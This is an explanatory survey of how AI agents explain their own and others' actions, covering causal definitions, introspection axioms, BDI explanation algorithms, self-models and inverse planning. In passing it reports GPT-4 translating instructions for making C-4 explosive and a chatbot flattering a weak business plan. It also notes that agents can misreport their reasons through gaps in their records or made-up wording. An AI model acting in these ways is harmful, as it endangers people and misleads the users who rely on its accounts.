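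The answers also depend on who builds the model. Halpern defends this dependence by arguing that if a model includes variables for the mechanism, we presumably care about the mechanism. He also concedes that he knows no convincing way to argue that a definition of cause is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) distinguishes twelve formal definitions, one equivalent to Halpern's latest. Two systems could therefore agree on every fact about Rob and still disagree about why it sent the message.

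The idea of an intervention, at least, seems optional. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Lorini co-wrote, uses ordinary counterfactuals in the style of the philosopher David Lewis. "If p were true, q would be true" holds if q is true in all the states closest to the actual one in which p is true. A state is closer the more it preserves of both the facts and the causal rules, which the model stores separately. In the paper's example, a video game character jumps when the player presses a certain key. If the player pressed it, the character *might* jump, but we can't yet conclude that it would, because in some of the closest states the character stays still and the rule about the key no longer holds. If we also assume that the rule stays in place, we can conclude that the character would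 jump. The paper proves that such counterfactuals are enough to state Halpern's definition. Checking whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete, so a computer needs only a manageable amount of memory but may need a very long time.

### Explaining to someone who already knows part of the story

Whether G explains A depends on who is asking, unlike whether G caused A. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job needs to hear how asbestos fibres lead to cancer, while someone who already knows that needs to hear about his job.

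They represent a listener's knowledge as the set of situations she considers possible. X then explains an outcome to her under these conditions:

> EX1: The outcome occurs in every situation she considers possible.
> EX2: In every such situation where X is true, X is sufficient to cause the outcome.
> EX3: No smaller part of X meets EX2.
> EX4: She considers it possible that X is true and possible that it is false.

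Suppose Ann did not ask for the weather. She knows that Rob expects the temperature to influence her, but she can't tell whether Rob wants her to cycle, sends a weather report every morning by default, or both. Rob's goal of getting her to cycle explains the message to her because she did not know about it and, on the 2005 definition of cause, it would be a cause whether or not Rob also has the default setting. Once Rob has told her about the goal, it fails EX4 and can't explain the message to her again.

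If Ann is also unsure what Rob believes about her, she can imagine a case where he wants her to cycle but doesn't expect the temperature to matter, and the default setting sent the message. The goal alone now fails EX2, and the full explanation is the goal together with the belief. Halpern and Pearl still count the goal as a partial explanation. Its "goodness" is the probability that it would be a sufficient cause, given that it is true. If Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that Rob holds the belief, given that he has this goal and sent this message, the goodness is 0.8.

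None of the four conditions requires the explanation to be true. If the default setting was off all along, "it was the daily weather report" would still count as an explanation for Ann as long as she thought the setting might be on. Halpern and Pearl note that one can add truth as a further condition, and one clearly should when judging self-explanations. EX4 also implies, oddly, that if Rob already knew everything about why it sent the message, nothing it told itself could count as an explanation.

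### Whose belief, and about whose goal?

With Cause(X, Y) for "X is an actual cause of Y", Lorini's two kinds of explanation look like this:

> Self-explanation: Bel(Rob, Cause(Goal(Rob, Ann cycles), Rob tells Ann the temperature))
>
> Others-explanation: Bel(Rob, Cause(Goal(Ann, Ann stays cool), Ann drives))

The formulas have the same structure, but in a self-explanation the agent who has the belief also has the goal. The listener does not appear in the formula. To explain itself to Ann, Rob needs the additional goal that Ann come to believe the causal claim, which nests her belief inside Rob's goal.

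Few existing logics can express all of this. De Lima and colleagues' language can express the beliefs and desires of any number of agents but has no causes, while Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues' language has causes but no agents. The two are built so similarly that combining them looks feasible. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) combines knowledge with counterfactuals and allows each agent its own causal model, so Rob and Ann could disagree about what would have happened otherwise. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) probably comes closest to what Lorini wants, since its goal is to add motivations to an earlier logic of what agents know about causes. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) takes a more direct approach, deriving desires, beliefs and valuings from the tree of goals that the agent's program follows.

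### Introspection as an axiom

So far, nothing makes the self-explanation any easier for Rob to arrive at than the others-explanation. Logicians usually supply the difference with two axioms, which hold for any agent i and any statement p:

> Positive introspection: if Bel(i, p), then Bel(i, Bel(i, p)).
>
> Negative introspection: if not Bel(i, p), then Bel(i, not Bel(i, p)).

Both come from assumptions about which states an agent considers possible. For positive introspection, the relation has to be transitive, meaning that if Rob considers state A possible, and in A would consider state B possible, then Rob already considers B possible. Suppose Rob believes that it is raining. Then it is raining in every state Rob considers possible and, by transitivity, in every state Rob would consider possible from those states. So in each of those states Rob believes that it is raining, which means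 that Rob believes that it believes it is raining.

Negative introspection requires the relation to be Euclidean, meaning that if Rob considers two states possible, it would consider each of them possible from the other. If Rob does not believe that it is raining, it considers some dry state possible. It would also consider that dry state possible from every state it considers possible, so in each of those states it does not believe that it is raining.

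De Lima and colleagues leave introspection out of their logic but describe a simple way to add it. A state would count as possible for an agent only if the agent has the same belief base in that state as in the actual one. Since desires are entries in the same base, Rob would then also know what it wants. The two axioms above don't give Rob this knowledge, because they cover only belief.

No such principle holds between different agents. The added condition keeps Rob's list fixed across the states he considers possible, but Ann's list can vary. Suppose that Ann wants to stay cool, and that Rob considers two states possible, one in which her list contains this desire and one in which she only wants to avoid carrying a heavy bag. Rob then does not believe that she wants to stay cool, and both axioms still hold. He can rule out the second state only by learning something about Ann.

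What an agent can learn about causes depends on what it can observe. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, illustrate this with a Dutch auction, in which the price falls at every step until somebody bids. Bidder 2 bids at the second step and wins, while Bidder 1 waits until the third. Bidder 1 lost because it didn't bid at either of the first two steps. But if Bidder 1 can't see the other bids, then for all it knows Bidder 2 bid at the first step, and bidding at the second would already have been too late. Bidder 1 therefore doesn't know why it lost, but would know if the auction displayed everyone's bids. Finkbeiner and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether a system gives its agents enough information to work out such causes, and it can handle systems with up to several thousand states.

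The introspection axioms have a similar gap, because no standard axiom guarantees that if a goal caused an action, the agent believes the goal caused it. A fully introspective Rob would know that it wanted Ann to cycle and that it believed she had asked for the weather, but might not know which of its routines had sent the message.

The axioms overstate how well agents know their own beliefs. Suppose Rob believed that it believed p when it didn't. By negative introspection, it would also believe that it did not believe p, so its beliefs would contradict each other. An agent with consistent beliefs can therefore never wrongly think that it believes something. Yet Kate makes this mistake when she takes her therapist's word for it that she distrusts her mother. Because the axioms exclude such cases by stipulation, they can't help anyone find out whether a given agent has access to its own states.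 They fairly describe a program whose designer made its list of beliefs and goals readable. For a person or a language model, they are a hypothesis, which is false for people if cases like Kate's occur.

### McCarthy's robots

John McCarthy thought engineers would have to build introspection into AI systems. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995), a program is conscious of itself if it has certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind. Information is conscious if the program can observe it, and observing it gives the program further conscious knowledge about it, which McCarthy called introspective knowledge. The paper presents preliminary parts of a logical language in which a robot could represent its own state of mind. McCarthy also wanted programs to record the "pedigrees" of their beliefs, so that they could answer questions like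 "Why don't I believe p?" With similar records for its actions, Rob could tell which routine had run.

Lorini cites this work for the claim that logic can capture introspection. It shows that a program can store and use sentences about itself, but whether those sentences are true depends on how the program gets them. Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, suggests that an agent can find out whether it knows p by putting p to the same routine it uses for answering questions. If the routine returns yes, the agent concludes that it knows p, and if it returns no, that it doesn't. The routine can do some reasoning before it answers, just as you may never have considered whether Copenhagen is north of Rome and yet be able to answer almost at once. But the routine has to stop at some point, so the agent does not end up knowing everything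 that follows from its beliefs.

An agent can also use such self-knowledge as evidence about the world. When somebody asks Schubert's imagined robot whether anyone phoned, it can infer that nobody did, because it was within earshot, would have heard the phone, and remembers no call. If it had been out of earshot for an hour, it would know not to draw this conclusion.

Schubert's procedure is better than an axiom because one can check whether a program carries it out. It is introspection in that Rob's answer depends on Rob's own stored state, but it isn't privileged, since an operator could run the same routine and get the same answer. Schubert also holds that a program can recount and justify its actions without much of a self-model. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which moved blocks in a simulated world, could explain what it had done but, in Schubert's view, didn't really understand its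 explanations. If what SHRDLU did counts as self-explanation, Lorini's word "presupposes" is too strong.

### Causes that are not reasons

The causal part of the formula also has Davidson's problem of the climber who loses his grip. The problem arises with the faulty Rob, whose goal triggers a stock weather message by overflowing its memory. Every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition counts that goal as an actual cause, since there would have been no message without it.

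Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a different test, which varies the outcome instead of the goal. Roughly, an agent acts in order to bring about an outcome if some alternative action would have been at least as good for the agent, had it also produced that outcome whenever the chosen action would. Suppose Rob gains 1 point if Ann cycles and loses 0.1 for interrupting her, and that his message raises the chance that she cycles from 30% to 60%. Sending it is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 on average, and silence is worth 0.3. If Ann would cycle just as often without the message, silence would be worth 0.6, which is better than 0.5, so Rob sent the message to get her to cycle. Now suppose the message also woke Ann's baby. Silence would still be worth only 0.3 if the baby were certain to wake anyway, so waking the baby was not part of Rob's reason for sending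 the message.

The full definition allows for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, wants her friends to think well of her and wants the tax deduction, but she would keep her money if she could have only one of these. Under the test, her reasons are the smallest set of outcomes that would make keeping the money just as good if she got them without giving. That set includes all three outcomes but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

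This test gives the right answer for the faulty Rob. The overflow would have triggered the message even if Ann had been certain to cycle anyway, so Rob did not send it to make her cycle. Ward and colleagues also apply their definition to a deviant case from the philosophical literature. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. They use Louis's own causal model, in which the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, and conclude that he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

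This does not help with the climber, who knows who is on the rope. If the rope had been about to snap anyway, the thought of letting go might never have occurred to him, and his hand would have stayed closed. His movement depends on the outcome much as an intentional action would. A model of this kind takes as given which variables are the agent's decisions, so it can exclude his movement only if someone specifies that opening his hand was not a decision.

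Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version of the test for systems whose beliefs nobody can read, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system still acts the same way. They tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, so by this test it had been trying to get them an ambulance. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, it refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous.

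## How does a program work out the reasons for its own action?

Rob can know all its goals and beliefs and still be unable to tell which of its routines sent the temperature message. A BDI agent, a long-established kind of program named after the beliefs, desires and intentions that specify its behaviour, can usually answer such questions about itself. It chooses its actions by consulting explicit entries and can log each choice as it makes it, so it can explain an action mostly by finding the right entries.

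### How a BDI agent decides what to do

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey of attempts to add learned components to such programs, describes the basic cycle. The agent updates its beliefs about the world, generates desires from them, and discards those it can't realistically achieve. The desires it chooses to pursue are its intentions. Intentions, unlike desires, must be consistent with one another. For example, Rob could want Ann to cycle and also want never to interrupt her, but it could not intend both on a morning when only a message would get her onto her bike.

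In practice, adopting an intention usually means picking a plan from a library that a programmer has written. In the version that Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, use for a household robot, a plan has a trigger, a condition and a body. One of Rob's plans might look like this:

> Trigger: Ann is about to leave for work.
> Condition: Rob believes that it is dry and not too hot.
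> Body: Tell Ann the temperature.

When the trigger occurs, the program checks the condition against its current beliefs and can adopt the plan if the condition holds. The plan's body may contain both actions and further goals, which trigger their own plans. Researchers draw the resulting hierarchy as a goal-plan tree, with the program's main goal at the top and single actions at the bottom.

The example that runs through much of this research comes from *Why Bad Coffee?* by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2021). An agent at a university wants coffee and has three ways to get it:

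- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Take own card, if the agent has one
      - Borrow a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Make the coffee
  - Get office coffee, if the colleague with a pod machine is in her office (do in order)
    - Go to her office
    - Take a pod
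    - Make the coffee
  - Get shop coffee, if the agent has money (do in order)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Collect the coffee

Kitchen coffee is free but bad, office coffee is free and good, and shop coffee is very good but expensive. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For example, the agent must have a card and be in the kitchen to make coffee there.

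### From the tree to a list of reasons

Winikoff and colleagues' algorithm takes the tree, the record of the agent's actions, and a question such as "why did you do X?". It returns a set of factors, mainly desires, beliefs and valuings, which are Malle's three kinds of reason. If X is not in the record, the algorithm treats the question as making no sense and in effect answers "I didn't".

The algorithm finds the desires by climbing the tree from X and collecting the goals above it. It skips every goal where the agent had to choose one option, because the chosen option is more informative. A listener who hears "I wanted kitchen coffee" already knows that the agent wanted coffee.

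The beliefs listed as reasons for X come partly from the conditions that made X possible. These are the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, and any conditions attached to X or to the goals above it. The algorithm drops a precondition if an earlier step was guaranteed to make it true, so an agent that bought coffee would not cite being in the shop, since it had just walked there. If another option was unavailable when the agent made its choice, the list also includes the failed condition that made that option unavailable.

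The remaining options are those the agent could have taken but did not. For each one, the algorithm adds the valuing that the agent preferred the option it took.

Suppose the agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee there. It had money and could have borrowed a card, but the colleague with the pod machine was out. When someone asks why it took its own card, the algorithm returns six factors, as *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* works out:

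| Factor | Kind | Where it comes from | Kept if the question adds "instead of a colleague's card"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | Goal above the action | No |
| It had its own card | Belief | Precondition of the action | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | Condition on the kitchen option | No |
| The colleague with the pod machine was out | Belief | Failed condition on the office option | No |
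| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Available option it did not take | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | Available option it did not take | No |

Only one desire appears because the other two goals above the action, getting coffee and getting a staff card, were choices.

The 2021 algorithm can also return two kinds of factor that are not on this list. The first is a later step that the action prepared for. For example, the agent might go to the kitchen in order to make coffee there. The second is a failed attempt. If the agent had walked to the colleague's office and found that she had left for a meeting, its reasons for going to the shop would include having tried and failed to get coffee from her.

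A second algorithm turns the factors into English. The programmer has to annotate each option with its quality, cost and distance, and specify how much each matters. An agent could then explain that it went to the kitchen because the kitchen was cheaper and closer than the shop, even though the coffee was worse and quality mattered most.

### Instead of what?

An explanation that lists six factors is long for a question about a card. People who ask why an agent did X usually have an alternative in mind, which researchers call the foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* uses the foil to filter the factors.

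Suppose someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's. Both actions serve the same goals, so neither wanting kitchen coffee nor the availability of a staff card can explain the difference. The agent had also chosen the kitchen before the question of whose card to use came up, which rules out the colleague's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. The remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred using it to borrowing one. The filter also discards the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that someone who asks about an action found nothing odd in what came before it.

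How many factors the filter removes depends on the foil. If the question were why the agent took its own card instead of going to the shop, the two actions would branch apart at the top of the tree, and by the paper's definition all six factors would stay. These include the absence of the colleague with the pod machine, which has nothing to do with the shop. When the questioner names no foil, the algorithm checks every valid one and keeps a factor if it would stay for at least one of them, so all six factors also stay when the question about the card is unspecific.

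In the paper, Michael Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive answers usually are. He generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the full and contrastive answers for every action and every valid foil. The median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly constant once the full answers had more than ten factors.

### Do people want these explanations?

Winikoff and colleagues described the coffee scenario to 109 people, told them what the agent had done, and asked them to rank five explanations. An explanation that combined a valuing with beliefs ranked above most others, as did one that gave only a concrete valuing, such as that this coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Explanations that gave only beliefs, or the goal and the beliefs that had made the action possible, ranked lower. A vague valuing, that this was the best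 possible coffee available, generally came last, except in the group whose agent had gone to the shop, where it happened to be a good explanation. People seem to want to know which option the agent preferred and which alternatives it preferred it to.

A second study, *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023), asked people to imagine a phone assistant called SAM that unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket home. The odds that people would prefer an explanation were about eleven times as high when it included a valuing, slightly more than twice as high when it included beliefs, and 72% higher when it included desires. The odds were 69% lower when the explanation mentioned what an action prepared for, but only one of the five explanations did this, and it was also the longest.

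SAM's valuing was that the bus was faster than walking and that SAM believed speed mattered most to the user. This belief is about the user's mind, just as Rob's belief that Ann minds the heat is about Ann's.

Wang and colleagues studied a kitchen robot that a user has told to load dirty cups into the dishwasher. The robot goes to the dishwasher before picking up the cups, because it can't open the door while holding them. Across several such scenarios, 33 participants rated the usefulness of six types of explanation on a five-point scale. Explanations that cited the circumstances behind the surprising action averaged 4.38, longer lists of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88, and the bare goal averaged only 1.59. Stating the goal tells the user nothing new if they have just given it to the robot. Each additional point of surprise, also on a five-point scale, more than tripled the odds that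 a participant wanted an explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore gave their robot, for each action, a list of the actions that the user would expect next. The robot explains any action that isn't on the list and then adds it, so that it doesn't explain the same sequence twice.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports an experiment on whether explanations increase trust. Winikoff randomly assigned participants to receive full explanations, contrastive ones or none, and analysed 104 responses after excluding inattentive and inconsistent ones. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. On a five-point scale, median trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, at 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone.

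However, the group that read no explanations had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those of either group that read them. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

When participants compared the two types side by side, they preferred the contrastive answer in two scenarios and the full answer in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. Badly chosen foils may explain the mixed results. In one scenario, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The foil was tossing the pancake in the air, so the contrastive answer was that the robot had a spatula. Only the full answer mentioned that the first side was ready, which would explain why the robot flipped the pancake at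 that moment. In another scenario, a drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station. The contrastive answer was that it was not yet at the station, while the full answer mentioned the battery.

### Reading the record that drove the action

These programs introspect by reading a record. The record is good evidence of their reasons because the same entries drive their behaviour. For example, when the coffee agent cites its belief that it has a card, it is referring to the entry that the program checked before letting the agent take the card. The agent would not have taken the card without that entry.

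Rob had two sufficient grounds for its message, answering a request and promoting cycling. A programmer can put these into separate plans and have the log link every action to the plan that produced it. Rob can then look up which plan produced the message.

*Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) extracts still more information from the log. The program finds the plan behind an action and the most similar plan that would have produced the foil. It then lists the conditions that only the foil's plan required and searches backwards for the events that made them false. In the main example, a household robot orders beer online instead of fetching one from the fridge. Winikoff's method would give the lack of available beer as the reason, while Ex-Plan also identifies when the robot stopped believing there was any.

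A user can also search the record by asking a series of questions. In the dialogue-based approach that Davies and Esfandiari describe, the user asks why the agent acted and gets a short answer, such as a belief. She then keeps asking "why?" until she finds where the agent's record differs from her own understanding of events. Suppose Ann expected a temperature message and asks why none came. Rob answers that it believed it was raining and, when she asks why, that its rain sensor reported water at 7.40. If Ann remembers watering the plants next to the sensor at 7.40, she has found the mistake. The drawback is that she may have to work through many answers to find it.

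An operator could get the same answers from the same tree and log, as with Schubert's routine. So Rob has privileged access only compared with someone like Ann, who sees just Rob's messages.

### When the record misleads

Such an explanation is reliably true only if the log is complete, the tree is the one that actually ran, the recorded preferences settle the choice between available options, and the wording matches the log entries. Even then, it is guaranteed to be right only about what the agent believed, and those beliefs may be false. For example, the agent may have believed that the colleague with the pod machine was out when she was in her office.

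If a program's log is incomplete, the program can wrongly deny doing something. Suppose the overflow that makes the faulty Rob send its stock weather message happens outside the planning system. The log won't include that action, and Rob will tell Ann it sent no such message when she asks. Some BDI programs also use rules to derive beliefs from other beliefs. Davies and Esfandiari point out that unless the log records these derivations, their method can't find the event that ruled out the foil.

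Valuings are the most doubtful part of these explanations. The algorithm infers that the agent preferred one option to another because both were available and the agent took the first. Rob uses much the same evidence to work out that Ann prefers cycling on cool days. If the program simply runs whichever available plan comes first in the file, the agent had no preference for its own card, and the reported preference is false. Davies and Esfandiari note that explaining such a choice properly would require the log to record why the program selected that plan. The inference is much more reliable if preferences drive the selection, as in *No Pizza for You* by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017), where agents consider the user's preferences and moral values when selecting plans. Otherwise, a BDI agent may look up its beliefs but infer its preferences from its behaviour, as an outside observer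 would.

An agent can also cite a true belief that was irrelevant to its action. The coffee agent cites its colleague's absence because that ruled out the office option, but the algorithm doesn't check whether the agent would have chosen the office if the colleague had been there. If it would have chosen the kitchen anyway, perhaps because the kitchen was closer, the absence made no difference and so did not cause it to take the card.

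The names of goals are another weak point, since the programmer chooses them and the algorithm copies them. Suppose a programmer calls one of Rob's goals "help Ann stay healthy", but the plans under it run only when the company car park is nearly full. Rob would give Ann's health as its reason, and its tree and log would contain no error.

### Explaining from a model of the design

A BDI agent's goal-plan tree is a direct abstraction of the plans it runs. Some other systems explain themselves using a separate description of how they work. *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model* (Goel, Sikka and colleagues, 2022) uses a Task-Method-Knowledge model. Tasks describe why the system does something, methods describe how, and knowledge describes what information it uses. Methods break tasks into smaller tasks, down to single steps.

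They applied this to Skillsync, a program that connects companies that want to train their staff with colleges that offer courses. Skillsync includes a question-answering agent called AskJill, which holds the model. To find out what AskJill would need to answer, the researchers collected 52 questions from focus groups with 15 participants, and more of these were about tasks than about anything else. If a user asks the reason for completing a training request, AskJill classifies the question as one about goals, looks up the goal stored for that task and puts it into a sentence. At the time of the paper, AskJill could answer questions only about Skillsync's tasks and vocabulary, so it could explain what a training request is for, but not why Skillsync recommended a particular course to a particular company.

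VERA, which helps students build and test ecological models, works similarly. According to *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents*, its developers wrote the model by hand from the software's documentation. When a user asks a question, the system classifies it, retrieves the most relevant parts of the model, and has the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo write the answer. The answers to 66 test questions got the highest rating for completeness, precision and accuracy, except that one was rated lower for precision. But the developer of the explanation module gave the ratings, and the questions were mostly general, such as what kind of data VERA learns from.

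VERA's simulations don't run on this model, so the explanations would go out of date if programmers changed the software without updating the model. Such errors are easier to notice when the agent also uses its self-model to correct itself. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an agent that corrects itself after a user complains that it has misunderstood them. The agent uses a Task-Method-Knowledge model of its own reasoning to find the task that led to the misunderstanding, then retrieves a procedure for revising what it has stored about the user. If the model pointed to the wrong task, the revision would probably fail, and the user could complain again.

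### Who writes the sentence

If a language model writes the answer, the text can also depart from the record. VERA's developers instruct GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer only from the files it receives and to say so when it doesn't know. This probably helps, but the model can still make up a plausible reason to fill a gap, and the user couldn't tell it from one in the files. A fixed algorithm for producing English, like that of Winikoff and colleagues, is clumsier but cannot add a reason that isn't among the factors.

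People can make such mistakes too. For the 2026 trust study, software generated the explanations and a person put them into English. According to the supplement to *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, two of the drone's full explanations cite a task to guide a first responder, although in both scenarios the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies. The cause may be a badly named goal or a mistake in the wording. The contrastive versions left the task out, so the error may have contributed to the lower trust in the drone's full explanations.

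### Learned components

Machine learning causes different problems depending on where the programmer uses it. Suppose a neural network judges from a camera image that the first side of a pancake is ready. The robot can still truthfully say that it flipped the pancake because it believed this. But if someone asks why the robot believed this, the record goes back only to the network's output, and the network itself contains only unlabeled numbers.

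If a network also chooses between the available plans, the log can record which plan it chose, but any valuing given in the explanation is again a guess based on that choice. If a network picks every action directly, there is no goal-plan tree to trace. For such systems, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* suggests modelling the agent's observed behaviour and using that model to ascribe beliefs and intentions to it, as an outsider would have to.

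## How does an agent work out someone else's reasons?

Rob can look up its own goals but not Ann's, so to explain why she cycled this morning, it has to reason backwards from what it saw her do. Most formal methods assume that she acts roughly rationally and infer which beliefs and desires would have made her action likely. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed this as an account of how people understand each other. In this account, an observer reverses the reasoning that a planner uses to get from beliefs and desires to an action. The method is in effect a quantitative version of Dennett's intentional stance.

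Suppose Rob thinks that Ann cares mainly about either saving money or comfort, and considers the two equally likely. It estimates that she would cycle with probability 0.8 if her motive were money and 0.3 if it were comfort. When she cycles, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

> Pr(money | cycles) = Pr(cycles | money) × Pr(money) ÷ Pr(cycles)
>
> = (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.73

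If she cycles again the next day, and nothing except her motive links the two choices, Rob's confidence that she cares mainly about money rises to 88%. If she drives instead, it falls to 43%, because she would drive 20% of the time to save money and 70% of the time for comfort. Rob's initial belief matters too. If Rob had initially thought there was only a 10% chance that she cared mainly about money, the first day's ride would have raised this to just 23%.

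Rob also needs a way to set the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. A common method is to give each option a utility, a number for how much Ann values it, and to make the probability that she picks it proportional to exp(β × utility). The constant β measures how reliably she picks the better option. With β = 1, a probability of 0.8 means that the utility of cycling is about 1.4 higher than that of driving. If β were very large, she would almost always pick the better option. If it were 0, she would pick at random, and Rob could learn nothing from her actions about what she wants.

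### When several reasons fit

Like the chatbot that praised a weak business plan, Ann may have acted on any of several pairs of belief and desire. If she drives, she might want comfort and expect rain, or she might want to save money and believe that her employer pays for the fuel. If each pair makes driving 90% likely, seeing her drive doesn't change their relative probability, even if she drives every day of a wet month. Rob needs a day on which the two pairs predict different actions, such as a cloudless one. Until then, it can only rely on what it thought beforehand, or ask her.

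The problem gets worse if Rob cannot assume that Ann is rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which gives the value she places on outcomes, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, her rule for what to do in each situation. Every pair for which p(R) = π fits her behaviour perfectly. For example, if Ann wants to save money and always chooses the best way to do so, she behaves exactly as she would if she wanted to waste money and always chose the worst way. Nothing she does could rule out the second explanation, absurd as it sounds. The paper argues that preferring the simplest description does not solve the problem.

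*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) states the result in terms of information. R and p together contain more information than the behaviour π, because they determine π but π doesn't determine them. The paper assumes that an observer who knows p as well as π can deduce the person's preferences, since p describes how her choices depart from perfect rationality. Rob therefore needs Lorini's assumption that Ann is minimally rational, or something like it, to work out what she wants, however long he watches her.

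People seem to make such assumptions by default. In an experiment from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants saw an agent choose where to eat and wrote explanations for its choice. Explanations that cited the agent's preferences or a false belief were more common than those that cited time inconsistency, the tendency to plan one thing and then give in to another when it is close at hand. People apparently look for a mistaken belief before they conclude that someone is acting against their own plans.

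### How closely the method matches people

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a full version of inverse planning against human judgements. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides the only other parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees a Lebanese truck there, turns back and eats at the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, even though none ever appears.

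For a single action, the model works like this:

> Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here S is the situation, P is what the agent sees, D is what he wants, A is his action, and B stands for his beliefs before (B₀) and after (B₁) he looks. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Read from right to left, the formula starts with how plausible each combination of beliefs, desires and situation is. It then multiplies this by how likely he is to see what he sees from where he stands, to update his beliefs accordingly, and to act as he does given his new beliefs and his desires. The Mexican-food explanation comes out as the most probable because it makes both the detour and the return likely.

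Sixteen people watched 73 such scenarios and rated how much the agent wanted each truck and what he had believed at the start. Their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a simplified model whose agent always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. For another that ignored the effort of walking, they were 0.75 and 0.10. In a second experiment, people used someone's route to work out where three hidden food carts were. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, and no alternative model's was higher than 0.63.

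The results are less clear for beliefs than for desires. A crude rule based on which way the agent moved predicted people's belief ratings about as well as the full model, with a correlation of 0.77, although it did worse on desires, at 0.62. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their original 78 scenarios because no rational agent would have acted that way, and one would expect the method to do poorly in such cases. Most importantly, the hungry student was a triangle moving across a screen, so there was no fact about what he wanted. The high correlations therefore show that the method explains others much as people do, not that its explanations are correct.

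### Recognising a plan

Engineers developed a similar method. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, gave a program a list of goals an agent might have, along with the effects and costs of the agent's possible actions. A goal explains the observed actions if at least one lowest-cost plan for reaching it includes them in the order they were observed. The program calculates the lowest cost of reaching each goal, with and without the requirement that the plan include those actions in that order, and keeps the goal if the two costs are equal.

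In one example, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. An observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. These moves fit shortest routes to I and K, but not to C, so the program rules out C. It cannot choose between I and K. The program also assumes that the agent always takes a shortest route, so it would rule out every goal if the agent wandered slightly.

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), replaced this strict test with Bayes' rule. For a goal G and observed actions O, let Δ be the lowest cost of reaching G with a plan that includes O, minus the lowest cost of reaching it with a plan that does not. Then:

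> Pr(O | G) ÷ Pr(not O | G) = exp(−β × Δ)

Suppose Ann turns left out of her gate. The office is 10 minutes away if she turns left and 12 otherwise, so Δ is −2. The station is 15 minutes away if she turns left and 11 otherwise, so Δ is 4. With β = 0.5, she would turn left with probability 0.73 if she were going to the office and 0.12 if she were going to the station. If Rob thought both equally likely beforehand, it should now be 86% confident that she is going to the office. She could still be taking the long way to the station, perhaps to post a letter.

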